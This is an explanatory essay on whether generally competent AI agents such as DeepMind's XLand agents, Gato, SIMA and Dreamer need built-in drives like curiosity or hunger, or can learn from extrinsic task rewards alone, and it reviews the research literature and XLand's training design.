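# Generalist agents trained only on extrinsic task rewards

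## What counts as a built-in drive, and what as a task reward?

A generalist agent is an AI system that can carry out many different tasks, such as playing unfamiliar games or moving a robot arm, whereas most earlier AI agents could do only one. Many psychologists and some AI researchers hold that broad competence develops from drives, which are built-in tendencies to value certain states whatever the task, such as hunger, curiosity or the wish for company. Since 2021, researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) have built several agents with fairly broad competence while specifying little more than tasks. Whether these agents lack drives depends partly on what counts as a drive.

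Five systems matter most here. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on a vast family of games in XLand, a simulated 3D world with program-generated terrain, objects and goals. The Adaptive Agent, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023), works in an extended XLand and gets better at an unfamiliar task within minutes. Gato, from *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), is a single neural network that learned 604 tasks by copying recorded behaviour. SIMA, from *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), follows instructions in ordinary language across many 3D environments. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor. Dreamer is a learning algorithm whose third version, from *Mastering Diverse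 Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, with no human play to copy.

### Reward, in a small example

The XLand agents, the Adaptive Agent and Dreamer all learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical score. The basic terms here follow the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018). In one of the book's examples, the agent is a robot that collects cans. At each step, its observation is whether its battery is high or low, and it takes one of three actions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to base and recharge. Its reward is the number of cans it collects. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot.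 The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. For this robot the policy could be a short table, while in the systems above it is a neural network.

A good policy has to look further than the next reward, so the quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.9, each search finds one can, and a rescue subtracts three points. If the robot searches with a low battery, it gets one can and then needs rescuing, for a return of 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. If it first recharges and then searches twice, its return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Training therefore shifts the policy towards recharging, although recharging itself gives no reward. Hafner and colleagues use a discount of 0.997 for Dreamer, so a reward loses half its weight after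 about 230 steps, which is less than twelve seconds of play in Minecraft.

The can robot goes to the charger because doing so leads to more cans and fewer rescues, not because it has a built-in drive to recharge. It would probably learn to do so even if rescues carried no penalty, since a stranded robot collects no cans. An observer who watched only its behaviour could easily conclude that the drive was built in. To find out whether a tendency is built in, one has to look at how the designers computed the reward.

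Where the reward goes also matters. In the basic set-up, the learning algorithm uses it to change the network's weights. Once training stops, the designers can unplug the can counter and the robot will behave as before. XLand is close to this case. Stooke and colleagues left the reward out of the agent's observations, and only a component that estimates returns during training received the previous step's reward. The Adaptive Agent differs because its network takes in the previous reward along with the image and the goal. Its weights stay fixed during a test, so it has to work out from memory which attempts succeeded, and the reward is part of the evidence.

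We cannot tell what an agent aims at just from the fact that it was trained on task rewards. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that such training need not produce a "reward optimizer", which Turner defines as an agent that would reliably choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. His example is the difference between receiving the reward for pizza and actually eating pizza. Training that reinforces eating pizza need not produce an agent that prefers the reward. The essay covers only "model-free policy gradient" methods, which make actions more likely when good returns follow them and use no explicit model of the environment. Dreamer falls outside that class because it predicts rewards and trains its policy on the predictions. The Adaptive Agent is also a harder case because, by the Adaptive Agents Team's account, its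 training puts a learning procedure inside the agent's memory, and that procedure might itself pursue reward.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic motivation comes from psychology, where an extrinsically motivated person acts for a separate outcome and an intrinsically motivated one acts for the sake of the activity. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, applied the distinction to learning machines with a typology of possible rewards. In a follow-up paper, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, they refined the definition and warned against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who does homework to escape punishment by its parents has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who does it to get a good job one day has an internal motive, because no one else is applying pressure, but the motive is still extrinsic.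 Only a child who does it because they enjoy the problems has an intrinsic motive.

They needed a more exact criterion than enjoyment for machines, so they took one from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne: a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever those pieces mean. A score for surprise is intrinsic because the same formula applies to a camera image and to a joint angle. This criterion excludes a score for finding food or water, which assumes that a certain signal stands for food or water.

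Three types of reward fit the definition. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how events compare with the agent's predictions. The simplest is r = C · E, where E is the size of the prediction error and C is a constant. Another rewards learning progress, r = E − E′, where E′ is the error that remains on the same situation after the predictor has learned from it. A leaf blowing in the wind is nearly impossible to predict, so the first formula rewards an agent indefinitely for watching it, while the second soon gives almost no reward. Competence-based rewards depend on how the agent's result compares with a goal it set for itself, and may be given when the gap shrinks from one attempt to the next. Morphological rewards depend only on patterns in the current sensor readings, such as how strongly different sensors vary together. Oudeyer and Kaplan even count a reward for familiarity, C/E, as intrinsic,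 though it would tend to keep an agent in situations it already knows.

Prediction error can also be used in training without being a reward. Dreamer includes a world model, a network that predicts the observations and rewards that will follow given actions, and training reduces its errors. The policy gets no reward for those errors, so they do not make the agent curious or lead it to seek out surprising places.

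### Why the line blurs

Every reward in a computer comes from code that somebody wrote. Barto and Şimşek make a similar point about animals in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*. The textbook diagram puts the "critic" that gives the agent rewards in the environment, but an animal's critic is in its own head. A pat or a word of praise is a reward only because the brain turns it into one, and in that sense all reward is intrinsic. They therefore distinguish the two kinds by purpose. Extrinsic reward comes from a function designed for one problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching elevators, and intrinsic reward comes from a function meant to help with a wide class of problems. This does not quite match Oudeyer and Kaplan's distinction. For example, a penalty for low fuel that applies in every task isn't tied to any one problem, but it depends entirely on what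 the fuel gauge means.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that a sharp computational line separates built-in drives from task rewards. They put a simulated agent in a grid of 36 squares with two boxes that could hold food, and measured its fitness by how much it ate. They then searched some 54,000 reward functions for the one that led to the most eating. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function penalised a hungry agent 0.05 points for an ordinary step but only 0.01 for a step on which a box was half open, so the agent did better by opening boxes even while they were empty. By the time the food arrived, the agent had learned to reach the boxes, and it ate more than an agent with the best reward function based on eating alone. One could call the bonus for opening boxes a taste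 for play or an indirect reward for food. Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards lie along a continuum, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success.

An extrinsic task reward scores the agent for reaching an outcome that the designers set as the task, so it changes when the task does. An intrinsic reward is computed from the agent's own learning or experience, such as novelty or prediction error, and stays the same when the task changes. A practical way to place a reward on the continuum between the two is therefore to change the task and see which parts of the score remain. Drives also stay the same, but not all of them give intrinsic rewards. Hunger is a drive, for example, but a reward for relieving it is not intrinsic under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition.

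Early in training, Stooke and colleagues rewarded the XLand agents for any change in their task reward, so an agent was rewarded for reaching a goal and then for undoing it. The formula, |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|, uses only task reward, but it applied in every game and was meant to encourage exploration, so it is closer to a built-in drive than the formula alone suggests. A penalty for lost health is harder to classify. It belongs to the task if the game is about survival, but works like a fear of injury if it accompanies every task the agent ever gets. The test can't be applied to an agent with only one task, so it can't settle how to classify the small health term in Dreamer's Minecraft reward.

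### Bodily, social and epistemic drives

Arguments about drives often slide from one kind to another, and the evidence differs a good deal between them.

Bodily drives are the oldest in the literature. In the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 theory, all motivation comes from physical deficits such as hunger, thirst and pain, and whatever reduces a deficit becomes a habit. Engineers copy this scheme by monitoring a robot's power or temperature and rewarding it for keeping the reading within bounds. Psychologists often classify these needs as "extrinsic" motivation. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, an experiment with human adults, does so with food and the avoidance of pain. This report uses the term differently, so an agent with "only extrinsic rewards" cannot have a hunger drive unless getting food is its task.

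Social drives, such as the wish for company or approval, are easy to confuse with other motives in a machine. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, designers of social robots who use internal motivation mostly reward the robot for maintaining its internal needs, though one exception based the reward on errors in predicting social events. That robot would seek people out because they are hard to predict, so its drive is a form of curiosity. An agent also doesn't have a social drive just because its task involves cooperation.

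The epistemic drives are curiosity and the urge to become competent, and they became a separate family because Hull's theory could not explain them. Singh and colleagues report that under some conditions hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to explore them, and that monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to link exploration with food, and exploration keeps its appeal without any further pairing with food. These findings count against an explanation Hull's followers might have given, that the animals had learned to link exploration with food. Robert White added in 1959 that exploring does not restore the body to balance as eating does. Most claims about general intelligence involve this family of drives, which is also the one AI researchers most often build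 in on purpose.

### What one counterexample can prove

The claim that general competence requires some specified drive covers all possible systems, so a single generally competent system without that drive would refute it. A chess program has no curiosity, but it is not a counterexample because it only plays chess. A broadly capable agent is not a counterexample either if its designers rewarded it for novelty during the first week of training, even if they later stopped. The same worry applies to an agent that learned by copying agents or people who had the drive.

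A counterexample also applies to only one drive at a time. A generalist agent with no hunger but a large novelty bonus would show that hunger is unnecessary, but not that curiosity is. A failure proves little, because if an agent without curiosity never finds the diamond, it might still have found it with a better algorithm or more training.

Whether a drive helps is a separate question. In Singh and colleagues' grid, an agent rewarded only for eating still learned to feed itself, mostly by loitering near one box until it closed. The bonus for opening boxes was therefore unnecessary for eating, but the agent with the bonus ate more. To learn whether a drive is useful, researchers have to train the same agent with and without it and compare the results.

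The word "general" can describe an agent or an algorithm. Gato is a general agent because one network with one set of weights plays Atari games, captions images and stacks blocks with a robot arm. An XLand agent is also one network that plays many games, but those games all share the same physics and controls. Dreamer is a general algorithm. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, but they trained from scratch in each domain, so the agent that finds diamonds in Minecraft never learned to play Atari. They leave training a single world model across domains to future work.

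The difference limits which claims each system's results can refute. If Dreamer found diamonds without a curiosity reward, curiosity is not necessary for that long and difficult task, and the same learning procedure also works without it on many other tasks. That is strong evidence about learning from scarce rewards. XLand, the Adaptive Agent, Gato and SIMA are better test cases for claims about what a single mind needs to become competent at many things, because those claims are about agents rather than learning procedures.

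## Why might general competence need built-in drives?

Researchers who argue for built-in drives favor different ones. Some want curiosity, because an agent that seldom gets a reward has little to learn from. Others study how children develop and want agents that set their own goals. Those who study how bodies regulate themselves start from hunger and thirst.

### Finding the first reward

Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, each among four actions. A wrong choice ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after the tenth correct choice. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, so it needs 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average to get its first reward. Every attempt before that scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer an attempt that failed at the ninth step to one that failed at the first. With twenty choices, the average rises to about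 1.1 trillion attempts.

If the agent gets a small reward for each correct choice, it needs four guesses on average to find the first correct action. Once it repeats that action reliably, it can start guessing at the next. Ten steps therefore take about 40 guesses, and twenty take about 80. The number of attempts is slightly lower, because an attempt continues after a correct guess.

Curiosity can provide rewards along the way even when nobody knows the solution. If each correct choice leads to a situation the agent has rarely seen, the agent receives a novelty reward at every new step until it reaches the task reward. This works well only if wrong choices lead nowhere new. If they led into a large maze of unfamiliar rooms, the same novelty reward would make the agent explore the maze instead.

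The calculation shows that blind search fails on long chains, but curiosity is only one alternative. Designers who know the intermediate steps can reward them as part of the task. OpenAI did something similar for the video game Dota 2, and found that an agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly. Designers can also start with a chain of one step and add a step each time the agent succeeds. The agent then needs about 40 attempts in total, even though it is still rewarded only at the end of each task.

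Exploration can also come from the learning algorithm. In the experiment with food boxes, the best reward function based on eating alone gave the agent a small penalty whenever it was hungry. Singh and colleagues explain that this made the agent's initial estimates, which were close to zero, too optimistic. Any action it had tried soon looked worse than the ones it hadn't, so it tried those next. This could be called a kind of curiosity, though no part of the reward measured novelty, and the effect wears off as the agent's estimates improve.

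### Learning before there is a task

Children learn a great deal before anyone sets them a task. In 2004, Singh and colleagues wrote that what people learn through intrinsically motivated behaviour is "essential for our development as competent autonomous entities". They meant reusable skills that a person can later combine to solve practical problems. The bonus for opening empty food boxes helped the agent learn a skill of this kind.

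Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the use of curiosity in reinforcement learning to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. He proposed rewarding an agent for learning progress. If this works as intended, the agent gives itself a series of lessons suited to what it already knows.

Cédric Colas, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues have developed a related idea, "autotelic" agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An autotelic agent invents goals, chooses which to pursue, and scores itself on whether it reached them. For example, it might decide to stack two blocks, practise until it can, and then try three. The argument for such agents is that designers can list only the tasks they have thought of, but an agent in an open world will meet others.

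Like an agent with a task reward, an autotelic agent practises with a goal and gets a score for reaching it. The main difference is that the autotelic agent chooses its own goal. A designer could reply that a program can choose the goals instead, provided it generates enough of them and varies them enough. This reply is less convincing for a robot in an unfamiliar house than for an agent in a simulator, where a program can easily produce new tasks and check whether the agent has solved them.

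### A body to look after

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal's rewards come from the needs of its body. They describe the body by a list of variables H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal value h*, its set point. The drive is the distance from the ideal:

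D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m are adjustable. If both are 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. An outcome K, such as a meal, changes the body's state, and its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With both exponents at 2, an animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water has a drive of √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal of 3 units reduces the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. If the animal were short only of food, the same meal would reduce its drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If it lacked nothing, the reward would be −3, because the meal would push its body past the set point.

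Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close to the set point as it can, provided it discounts the future. If time runs in steps, the reason is a short piece of algebra:

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

The left side is the return. On the right, D₀ is the initial drive, which the agent can't change, so it can raise the return only by lowering later drives. Without discounting, the rewards over any period would add up to the first drive minus the last. An animal could then become dangerously cold without reducing its total reward, as long as it warmed up by the end.

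The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals were given a cue before each daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days, and when the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because warming up at the cue kept them closer to the set point overall.

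*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) extends the idea to AI. An agent with several needs can't stay at the first water it finds, because it also has to look for food. In simulations, agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating their internal states. Yoshida and colleagues see curiosity as a complement to this scheme, since it could help the agent find new resources.

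In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with vulnerable bodies, so that outcomes would be good or bad for the robots themselves. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) cites them for the point that the variables such an agent regulates are not arbitrary, because it depends on them to function.

These are good reasons to think that a body can be a source of goals, but weaker reasons to think that competence requires a body. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning algorithms are "completely insensitive" to the source of rewards, as long as the rewards stay within a bound. If a hungry agent learns to navigate by finding food, an agent that a designer rewards for finding food should learn to navigate too. A body would matter more for an agent that has to manage for years with no designer to set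 its goals, but that is a question about autonomy rather than competence.

### Which drives would a brain-like AI need?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks a general intelligence built like the brain would need very few human drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the theory of the brain behind this view. The part Byrnes calls the learning subsystem learns from experience during life. It includes the cortex and, by his estimate, makes up more than 90% of the brain. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, provides the rewards. According to *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety*, Byrnes traces all human desires, even the desire for justice, back to these innate rewards.

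Byrnes tentatively lists three things that the steering subsystem might have to provide for general intelligence: a curiosity drive, a drive to pay attention to certain things such as people and language, and some help in setting up the learning subsystem. Byrnes is fairly confident that the curiosity drive is needed, but only early in training. An agent that already knows a lot can seek out information because experience has taught it that information is useful, but a new agent has no such experience. Byrnes is less sure about the attention drive, but worries that curiosity alone would be undirected, and that an agent might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds.

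Byrnes lists social instincts, hunger, pain and disgust among the drives that general intelligence does not need. The main argument about social instincts is that people who differ greatly in them, including high-functioning sociopaths, are still generally intelligent. This is reasonable evidence that an intelligent agent does not need typical human social instincts. It is weaker evidence that the agent needs no social instincts at all, because Byrnes thinks sociopaths have some and they also grew up among other people.

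Byrnes uses "innate drive" for any built-in reward, including one that a programmer might invent, such as a reward for increasing a company's bank balance. Every reinforcement learning agent has a drive in that sense, so the claim that it needs one is trivial. It is more useful to test whether the agent needs curiosity at the start.

The main argument for curiosity early in training is that it helps an agent find its first reward. Intermediate rewards and easier starting tasks might also help, as might starting with a network already trained on human writing, though that may still rely on the curiosity of the people who wrote the text.

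### When a different reward works better

The most direct experimental support for built-in rewards comes from a series of simulations by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, among them the one with the food boxes. In each, they searched for the reward function r that leads to the highest average score on the designer's measure of success, F:

r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is everything that happens to the agent during its lifetime when it learns from r.

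In one of their 2009 experiments, Singh and colleagues put food in one corner of a grid and water in another. The designer's measure counted only the time steps on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not itself raise this measure, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised a hungry agent 0.01 points per step, or 0.05 if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best food-only one included some penalty for thirst. Too large a penalty made the agent spend so much time avoiding thirst that it ate too seldom.

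So a thirst drive can help an agent whose designer cares only about food. Another experiment found a similar benefit from something like curiosity. The agent was in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. It couldn't see a worm until it stood on the same square. It planned with a model that left out where it had recently looked, so it kept expecting food where it had found some before.

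An agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while one that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function, the agent ate about 409. That function weighted eating at 0.147 and doing things the agent had not done recently at 0.989, which made the agent search the corridors systematically.

The novelty reward may have been necessary for the forgetful agent, which did worse than chance without it, but an agent with better memory did not need it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compared the forgetful agent with one that kept track of which corridor ends it had checked since its last meal. The agent that kept track ate about 11.5 worms per hundred steps, against 7.5 for the forgetful agent with the novelty reward.

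Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With no planning, it behaved randomly whatever its reward. With a few steps of planning, a reward for novelty helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. Once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, the longest plan it ever needed, no other reward could improve on the designer's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the less limited an agent is, the less it gains from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

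The experiments show that built-in rewards are useful, but not that they are necessary. The search includes the designer's own measure as one of the possible rewards, so in principle the best reward can never do worse than that measure. How much better it does depends on the agent's limits, and since every real agent has limits, the benefit could be large in practice. But the search for a good reward also takes computing time, which the agent's score leaves out. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the earlier results "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources, because they show only that better reward functions exist.

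### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that a single simple reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. The paper opposes the view that each ability, such as perception or language, needs its own objective.

"Reward is Enough" (Silver et al., 2021) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that a reward can represent a goal. It argues that the natural world is so complicated that even a simple reward takes many abilities to collect. A squirrel that wants to minimise its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels about their location. On this argument, any agent that minimises its hunger very well must have those abilities, even if it was never rewarded for them separately.

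The choice of reward may not matter much either. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying technology, or found a company. On this view, maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich world requires general intelligence.

So far the argument describes what a highly successful agent would be like. To explain how one could arise, Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful enough agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment will develop these abilities in practice. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for every move before the end. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence. The same method worked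 for chess. AlphaZero succeeded with a sparse reward, but Go and chess are far simpler worlds than the squirrel's.

The chain of ten choices is a problem for the conjecture. An agent that maximises reward would make all ten correct choices, but this does not explain how an agent that is just starting to learn would find them. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how quickly an agent will learn, and they accept that one can construct environments where learning fails. They answer that agents can also learn from other signals, such as predictions of what they will observe or the behaviour of other agents.

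"Reward Is Enough" is more compatible with built-in drives than its title suggests. The squirrel in its example is rewarded by relief from hunger, a bodily drive. A footnote allows an agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal, and cites work on optimal rewards that Singh co-wrote. The paper also accepts that some knowledge has to be innate, as when a newborn gazelle runs from a lion. Someone could therefore believe that reward is enough and still build in curiosity. The paper's thesis concerns one reward in one world, whereas XLand gives its agents a huge number of separate tasks, so the success of the XLand agents supports the thesis only indirectly.

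Published replies to Silver and colleagues attack different parts of their argument. Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls their thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that the evidence consists of solutions that merely fit it. This complaint has some merit, because for almost any behaviour one can find a reward that the behaviour would maximise, so a good fit proves little. Silver and colleagues anticipated the objection and say they mean the stronger claim that many simple rewards would each produce the same broad abilities. One could test that by training the same agent on several unrelated rewards and comparing what it learns from each.

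The objection to using a single number as the reward does little to support built-in drives, because an agent could have several task rewards and no drives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) raise this objection in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They prefer a separate reward for each objective, so that an agent can weigh one against another. Hunger and thirst are a natural example, but Keramati and Gutkin's formula combines them into one quantity, which Vamplew and colleagues advise against.

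*Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* (2021) asks whether any environment would encourage reinforcement learning agents to design other reinforcement learning agents. Humans can do this, so a general intelligence should be able to as well. A designer could reward this ability directly by scoring an agent on how well the agents it designs learn. It is harder to say whether the ability would ever arise from a reward for something else, such as collecting pebbles.

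Other critics doubt that reward alone can produce general intelligence. *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects the idea that the complexities of intelligent behaviour are just complications on top of reward maximisation. An essay with the same title argues more specifically, from neuroscience, that several parts of the brain seem to learn from signals other than the main reward, and that some sensory systems learn without reinforcement at all. This is a good objection to the idea that reward is the only training signal an intelligent system needs, but it doesn't support building in drives such as curiosity or hunger. A signal can train part of a network without making the agent value anything, as prediction errors do in Dreamer's world model.

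### The claims in a form one can test

A testable necessity claim has to say which drive it means, what the agent starts with, and what it must be able to do. If it leaves out the last of these, its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as not general enough. The arguments above lead to these claims:

- **Curiosity for hard exploration.** An agent that starts from scratch, with no examples to copy, cannot learn a task that requires a long series of correct choices before the final reward unless it also gets rewards for novelty, surprise or learning progress. If the designers rewarded steps along the way, a successful agent would refute the claim only for tasks where such steps are known.
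- **Curiosity early in training.** This is Byrnes's claim, and it concerns general intelligence, so success at one hard task would not refute it. A counterexample would have to become broadly competent without a curiosity reward at any stage, and without learning from human text or human play.
- **Self-chosen goals.** An agent cannot learn to solve unfamiliar tasks across a broad family unless it sets some of its own goals in training. An agent that solved such tasks after training only on goals chosen by people or by a program would refute this. There could be a dispute if the program chose tasks according to the agent's learning progress, since that is also a standard measure of curiosity.
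- **Bodily needs.** An agent cannot become broadly competent unless it gets rewards, in every task, for keeping some internal variables near a set point. A broadly competent agent with no such variables would be a counterexample.
- **Social needs.** An agent cannot become broadly competent without a built-in reward for company or approval. Byrnes rejects this claim, and none of the other researchers discussed here defends it.

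## How did the XLand agents learn to play games they had never met?

XLand is a good test of the claim that an agent must set some of its own goals before it can solve unfamiliar tasks. A program generated the agents' training goals, and the researchers then tested the agents on games they had not seen in training. The agents scored in nearly all of these games, but they had learned from more than the task rewards.

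### Worlds, games and other players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of the other players. The world is a walled arena made of tiles at up to six heights, with ramps between levels. It contains black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, which roll, fall and block the way like real objects. Up to three players take part, and each carries a gadget. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting place.

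An agent receives its goal, a small colour image from its own viewpoint, and a few readings such as whether it is holding something. At each step it chooses how to move and turn, whether to grab, and whether to use its gadget. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed.

The game gives each player a goal in a small formal language. The basic statements of this language are called predicates, and each is either true or false at any moment. A predicate states that one thing is near another (within a metre), is on it, is holding it, or has it in view. Stooke and colleagues list 212 of them, and a goal can also use their negations. The word "and" joins predicates into an option, and the word "or" joins options into a goal. One goal might be:

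(hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube) or (see the opponent)

The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step when at least one option is completely true, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the opponent stays out of sight. If the agent takes 200 steps to carry the purple sphere to the yellow cube and stands there for the remaining 700, it scores 700. If it holds the sphere for the whole episode but never finds the cube, it scores 0, because a partly true option earns no reward.

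This language can express several familiar games. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. In a simple version of capture the flag, each player's goal is to have the same cube on its own floor and off the other player's. Players see only their own goals, so an agent has to infer the others' goals from their behaviour. Because reward depends only on the current state of the world, the language cannot express some simple instructions, such as touching the purple cube first and the yellow sphere afterwards.

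Each agent in the final generation met only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. Stooke and colleagues estimate that an arena of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ usable layouts. They also estimate that three options of three predicates each give more than 10¹⁸ different goals and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each of these agents played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million tasks. This took 200 billion steps, or about 845 years of play at normal speed.

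The tasks are less varied than these numbers suggest, because all 10¹⁸ goals come from four relations among a few kinds of object, and many differ only in colour. An agent that can find objects, carry them, stay close to them and keep them in view has most of the skills a typical goal requires. The difficulty comes from combining these skills in an unfamiliar maze while another player interferes.

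The researchers held some tasks out of training and used them only for testing. The program rejected any training world that matched a test world, and any training game that matched a test game, even if the games matched only after swapping colours. The agents therefore could not have memorised the answers. But the test games used predicates the agents had trained on, so the tests measured how well they handled new combinations of familiar parts.

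### A network built around its goal

The agents learned through V-MPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. It compares the results of recent actions with the network's predictions and makes the better half of those actions more likely, while limiting how far the policy can change in one update. It does not use a model of what will happen next in the world.

The network's design reflects the structure of the goals. A memory module takes in the images and readings but not the goal. A separate goal-attention module then uses the goal to select relevant information from memory. It estimates the return for the whole goal and the return the agent could expect from pursuing each option alone until the end of the episode.

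The reason for making separate estimates is a simple rule. A player that may satisfy either A or B can always ignore B, so having the choice can't make its best possible return worse:

V(A or B) ≥ max(V(A), V(B))

Here V is the return of the best possible policy. If the network's estimate for one option is higher than its estimate for the whole goal, the estimates break the rule. The module then uses the internal state for that option, and training corrects the estimates to satisfy the rule.

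In one test, an agent was carrying a black pyramid to an orange floor, one of its three options for earning reward. After about two and a half seconds, a yellow sphere came into view, and another option was to put the pyramid near that sphere. The agent's estimate of that option's value jumped, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. Stooke and colleagues see a hint of intentional decision-making in this switch, but it is less surprising given that the designers gave the network a separate estimate for each option and a mechanism for moving between them.

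Keeping the goal out of memory also helped the agent switch goals. In 500 simple test tasks, the researchers changed the goal partway through the episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost exactly as well as when they cleared its memory and started it on the new goal.

The network was also trained to predict, at each step, which of the predicates in its goal were currently true. The simulator supplied the correct answers, which a robot in a real house would need to get from some other source. Like the prediction errors in Dreamer's world model, this training shaped what the network represented without rewarding the agent. It probably helped the agent recognise when it had reached its goal, though none of the published comparisons isolates its effect.

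### Choosing which tasks to practise

If an agent practises on random XLand tasks, it wastes most of its time. It can't yet score on some of them and has nothing left to learn from others. A procedure that chooses which tasks an agent trains on next is called a curriculum, and in XLand it takes the form of a filter. The program proposes a task, lets the agent play it ten times, and lets a policy that acts at random play it ten times. The agent trains on the task only if all of the following hold:

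- the agent seldom gets a high score on it already
- the agent usually does better than random play
- random play does badly.

Stooke and colleagues give example thresholds under which the program rejects a task if any of the agent's ten attempts scores above 450, if any attempt fails to beat random play by at least 2 points, or if random play averages 5 or more. The program would accept a task on which the agent scores between 20 and 300 while random play scores 0. It would reject a task on which the agent scores 600 as too easy, and one on which the agent always scores 0 as too hard.

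The filter resembles curiosity because it keeps the agent working at the edge of its ability, but it doesn't measure learning progress. Stooke and colleagues mention that the program could compare the agent with its own past policy instead of with random play, which would show whether the agent had recently improved at a task. This would be close to Schmidhuber's proposal, except that the comparison would be used to choose tasks rather than to reward the agent. The team used random play, so the filter selects tasks of middling difficulty whether or not the agent is getting better at them.

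The worlds came from a similar process. The researchers trained a separate agent only to find one particular object, starting in an open room. A program made small random changes to the room and kept a new version if the agent succeeded in at least one of 100 attempts but fewer than half. As the agent improved, the worlds the program kept came to include long routes, forks and narrow paths that were easy to fall off.

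As the agents improved during the main training, easier tasks stopped passing the filter. This gradually moved the agents towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals with fewer options, without anyone having programmed that progression.

### Selecting for breadth

The best thresholds for the filter may change during training, so the researchers adjusted them using a method called population-based training. They trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds and learning rate. Every 100 million steps, a program looked for a pair in which one agent was clearly better. It then replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly changed some of the copy's settings, for example by raising or lowering the learning rate by a factor of 1.2.

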